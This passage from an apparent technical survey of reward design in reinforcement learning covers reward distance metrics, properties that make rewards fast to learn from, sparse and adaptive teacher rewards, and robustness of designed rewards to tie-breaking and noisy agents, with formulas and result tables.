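| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of runs | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
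| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good return in both mazes. Mirage had a distance close to zero unless the coverage included the place where its reward was wrong.

### Distance and learning speed

A limited agent can learn at different speeds from two rewards that have a distance of zero between them. In the four-cell corridor, the rewards shaped with Φ = V* and Φ = −V* are at distance zero, but a greedy Q-learner whose Q-values start at zero learns quickly under the first and may get stuck under the second.

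A large distance isn't evidence against an agent reward either, since the best reward in the Fish-or-Bait experiment sometimes punished the agent for eating the fish the designer valued most. Distances can help check whether an inferred reward is right, but choosing a reward for a particular agent requires other criteria.

Sowerby looked for properties that make a reward fast to learn from. The test environment was a small grid world with a goal and lava, where 20% of moves slip sideways. Of about 10 million random rewards, 5,000 made the target policy optimal, and Q-learning's progress varied widely among these. Two properties seemed promising:

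- The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best.
- The subjective discount is the smallest discount factor from which the target policy stays optimal all the way up to the real γ. A low value means that the agent can act correctly without looking far ahead.

Shaping never changes the action gap, so the gap cannot explain why the Q-learner did better with some corridor rewards than with others, but the subjective discount can. If we require an action gap of at least 0.01, as Sowerby did, the subjective discount is 0 with Φ = V*, 0.24 with the original reward and 0.41 with Φ = −V*. This order matches the Q-learner's performance, from best to worst.

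For a chosen subjective discount, Sowerby's method uses a linear program to find the reward with the largest gap whose values lie between −1 and 1. The bounds are necessary because doubling a reward doubles its gap without helping a greedy Q-learner that starts at zero. In the grid world, the usual reward is −0.04 per step, 1 for the goal and −1 for lava. The program changed the step reward to −0.022 and the goal reward to 0.61. The Q-learner's preferred action was then correct on 88,364 of 100,000 steps, up from 83,666.

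The two criteria conflict, since the gap can shrink to nothing as the subjective discount falls. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount.

Adding more rewards doesn't always speed up learning. In a chain of 60 states, Sowerby tried a reward of −0.7 at subgoals every three states, with −1 elsewhere and 1 at the goal. The Q-learner learned more slowly than it did without the subgoals. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal made learning much faster and lowered the subjective discount from 0.95 to 0.82.

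### Simple rewards and rewards that adapt to the learner

People sometimes have to read and check a reward, for example when it guides students in an educational game. Shaping with Φ = V* makes this inconvenient because almost every state gets its own number. Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, limits the number of states with non-zero rewards and looks for the most informative reward within that limit. It also requires any policy optimal under the new reward to be optimal under the original.

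To measure informativeness, Devidze computes how much better the target action is than each alternative over the next h steps, for several values of h. A reward loses points wherever this advantage is smaller than the full long-run advantage under the original reward. Shaping with Φ = V* gets a perfect score because it makes the advantage the same at every horizon. A greedy algorithm adds states one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the score.

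In a 7-by-7 grid with four rooms, rewards that Devidze placed by hand at five subgoals led a Q-learner to a suboptimal policy. Optimising the rewards at the same five subgoals fixed this, and rewards at three states chosen by the algorithm worked about as well. In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key before going to the goal. It learned nothing from the original reward but did learn from an optimised reward with a budget of five states.

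The most useful reward also depends on what the learner already does well. Devidze therefore proposes a second method, where a teacher chooses a new reward before each update. The teacher scores each candidate reward by how good the learner's policy would be after one update with it, measured by the target policy's advantages under the original reward.

Suppose a learner uses plain policy gradient and has two actions in each state. If it takes the right action with probability p, a small payment for that action improves its policy roughly in proportion to

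[p(1 − p)]² × the true advantage of the right action

A learner chooses the right action half the time in one state, where the advantage is 0.1, and 99% of the time in another, where the advantage is 1. If it visits both equally often, the same extra reward improves performance about 64 times as much in the first state, although a mistake in the second reduces performance ten times as much. Once the learner has mastered the first state, the teacher should move the extra reward elsewhere, so no fixed reward is best throughout learning.

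The method requires a teacher who knows both the target policy and the learner's current policy. Such a teacher could just reward the agent for following the target policy, so the method is most useful where the reward must also be simple.

### Rewards that survive ties and noise

A reward can make the desired policy optimal and still fail because another policy is equally good for the agent. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a designer who can only add to the agent's existing reward, within a budget. Their main example is a defender who makes fake machines in a computer network look valuable so that an attacker targets them instead of real ones.

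In one grid world without discounting, the agent can pass a decoy on the way to a target worth 2, or go to a different target worth 3. An added reward of exactly 1 at the decoy makes the routes tie, so whether the designer gets everything or nothing depends on how the agent breaks the tie. An added reward of 1.5 removes the tie, and the agent still passes the decoy if it values that reward at anything above 1.

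Wu and colleagues generalise this idea. For each policy, they consider the set of payments that make it optimal for the agent. Payments that make another policy equally good for the agent lie on the boundary of this set, so the designer should choose a point in the interior, ideally as far from the boundary as possible. An interior point exists exactly when the designer can get the best score without spending the whole budget, assuming the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. In the example, no such point exists when the budget is exactly 1.

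An interior point also protects against an agent that acts with noise. If the agent maximises reward plus T times the entropy of its policy, then

designer score ≥ (1 − 2T ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))) × best score

where |A| is the number of actions and b is the difference in the agent's return between its best policies and the next best, counting only policies without randomness. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, this guarantees 94% of the best score at T = 0.001 and 45% at T = 0.01. At T = 0.02 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

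The table compares the interior point farthest from the boundary with an ordinary optimal solution. The designer score is roughly the chance that the attacker ends up at a decoy. Both solutions should achieve the best score against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the designer's favour.

| Environment | Best score | Ordinary, worst tie-breaking | Interior, worst tie-breaking | Ordinary, T = 0.01 | Interior, T = 0.01 |
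|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-by-6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| 10-by-10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Attack graph | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 | 0.446 | 0.655 |

The ordinary solution happened to be nearly as good in the larger grid, but in the attack graph it lost more than half its score under bad tie-breaking. The interior solution required total payments of 4 in the attack graph, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary solution. The interior solution also doesn't protect against very noisy agents. At T = 0.1 in the larger grid, it scored 0.001, while a designer who knew T could have scored 0.194.

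The result on ties assumes that the states the designer wants the agent to reach are the same states where the designer can place rewards. Suppose the designer can place a reward only at the shared end of two equally long routes, but cares about a cell on one of them. Any positive reward leaves the routes tied, so the agent may miss that cell. To guarantee a good outcome, the designer would need a margin in the space of all rewards, including those the designer cannot change.

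Making a reward faster to learn from and making it more robust require different changes. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it leaves b unchanged. A designer can look for a reward that is faster to learn from among those at a STARC distance of 0 from the original. But these rewards are all equally vulnerable to ties, and those at the same scale have the same b.

Rewards that share only their optimal policies can have very different action gaps. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.25 for each forward step keeps the optimal policy but reduces the action gap in cell 4 from 0.19 to 0.0125. A Boltzmann-rational agent with T = 0.1 then steps forward from cell 4 53% of the time instead of 87%.
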